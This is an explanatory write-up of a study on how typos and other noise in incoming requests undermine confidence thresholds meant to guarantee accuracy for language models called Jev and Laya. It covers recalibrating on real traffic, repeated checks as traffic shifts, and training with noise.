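For Jev in English, *s* could be as high as 92%. The fine-tuned Laya had about 2.3 points of slack in Portuguese and lost 3.4, so its limit would be about 68%. A company whose traffic contains occasional typos might therefore keep its promise overall, but it could still break that promise for a group of writers whose spelling the model handles less well.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for accuracy among the accepted answers. In Portuguese, Jev was 93.9% accurate with either 10% typos or 10% mixed noise, but accuracy among accepted answers fell below the promised level in 48% of draws with typos and about 15% with mixed noise. On a separate test with news headlines, typos lowered Jev's overall accuracy by 0.5 points, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. But a threshold set on clean headlines to keep accepted answers at least 90% accurate failed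 in half of the draws, so a developer who checks only for a drop in overall accuracy could miss the problem.

### Labelling a sample of real traffic

The obvious remedy is to set the threshold on requests like those the system will receive, errors included. Brom recommends this but did not directly test a fixed threshold set on noisy requests. Calibrating the released Laya separately in each language is a similar test. With a threshold set on English requests, Laya met a 95% target in one of the 51 other language versions. With a threshold set by Learn then Test on 1,000 requests in the right language, it met the target in 35. However, the software then accepted a median of only 45 requests in 1,000, because Laya was much less accurate in most of these languages. This analysis was exploratory too.

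Setting the threshold on noisy text might add much less review work for Jev. Its accuracy on clean Portuguese requests was close to its accuracy on noisy English ones. With Learn then Test, the software accepted an average of 974 in 1,000 Portuguese requests, and the guarantee failed in 3% of draws. On clean English text, it accepted 994. If Jev's confidence ranks noisy English answers about as well as it ranks Portuguese ones, a threshold set on noisy text would send roughly 20 more requests in 1,000 for review.

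Simulated typos usefully supplement real messages but can miss the errors that matter. Brom's noise generator doesn't produce abbreviations, mixed languages or speech recognition errors. In a test on Portuguese fake news, typos hardly affected the fine-tuned Laya, but removing punctuation lowered its accuracy by 34 points. The model had learned to rely on punctuation to recognise fake articles. A labelled sample with added typos and intact punctuation would have made the threshold look safe.

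The labelled sample should be a random selection of all incoming requests. Many companies already have labels for the requests that people reviewed, but the model had low confidence on those requests, so their labels don't show how often accepted answers are wrong. To measure that, a company can also label a random 5% of the accepted answers. Each of these labels should count 20 times as much as a label from a reviewed request, because it represents 20 accepted answers.

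Checking 5% of accepted answers also produces labels slowly, yielding only 25 from every 500 answers. Even if all 25 were right, they would be too few to support a promise of 95% accuracy, which needs at least 59 labels.

### Checking again as traffic changes

Brom tested repeated checks on simulated streams of 9,000 Portuguese requests. The share of requests with 20% typing noise rose from zero to 100% and fell back every 2,000 requests. One version of the system chose a new threshold for each window of 500 requests with Learn then Test, using labels from the reviewed requests and from 5% of the accepted ones.

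| Method | Windows with accuracy below 95% |
|---|---|
| New threshold for every window | 1% |
| Updated accuracy estimates for each confidence level | 51% |
| Periodic retraining | 44% |

Choosing a new threshold for every window worked far better than the other methods, but it needed 334 labels per 1,000 requests. The labels came from the reviewed requests and 5% of the accepted ones, so people must have reviewed about 30% of the traffic. The method still had the lowest total cost of those tested when a wrong action cost ten times as much as a review. Brom wrote the plan before running this comparison, but the comparison was exploratory and did not correct for the number of methods compared.

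New thresholds are less effective when the requests themselves change. Another simulation added kinds of request that were not in Laya's training data. Even with a new threshold each time, accuracy among the accepted answers was below 95% in 37% of the windows after the change. Brom concludes that a person should decide what to do about the model after a change this large.

### Training with noise

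Training on noisy text can increase the slack by making the model more accurate on misspelled requests. Brom fine-tuned Laya again with random noise in half the training examples. In Portuguese, accuracy under 10% mixed noise rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, about halfway back to the clean accuracy of 96.4%. In English, it rose by 0.8 points. Accuracy on clean text didn't fall in either language, and the training needed no extra labels. These results were also exploratory, although Brom chose the 10% mixed condition for this comparison in advance.

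The paper doesn't report how often the retrained model met its accuracy guarantee on noisy text. If the software accepted every answer, the model's 94.6% accuracy would still fall short of a 95% guarantee, so it would need a new threshold as well.

Training with noise can also lower accuracy on clean text. When Brom trained the fake news model on articles without punctuation or capitals instead of the original text, its accuracy on such articles rose from 60.6% to 93.1%, but its accuracy on the original articles fell from 98.3% to 90.9%. Whether training this way is worthwhile depends on how much of the incoming text lacks punctuation, which is another reason to sample the traffic first.
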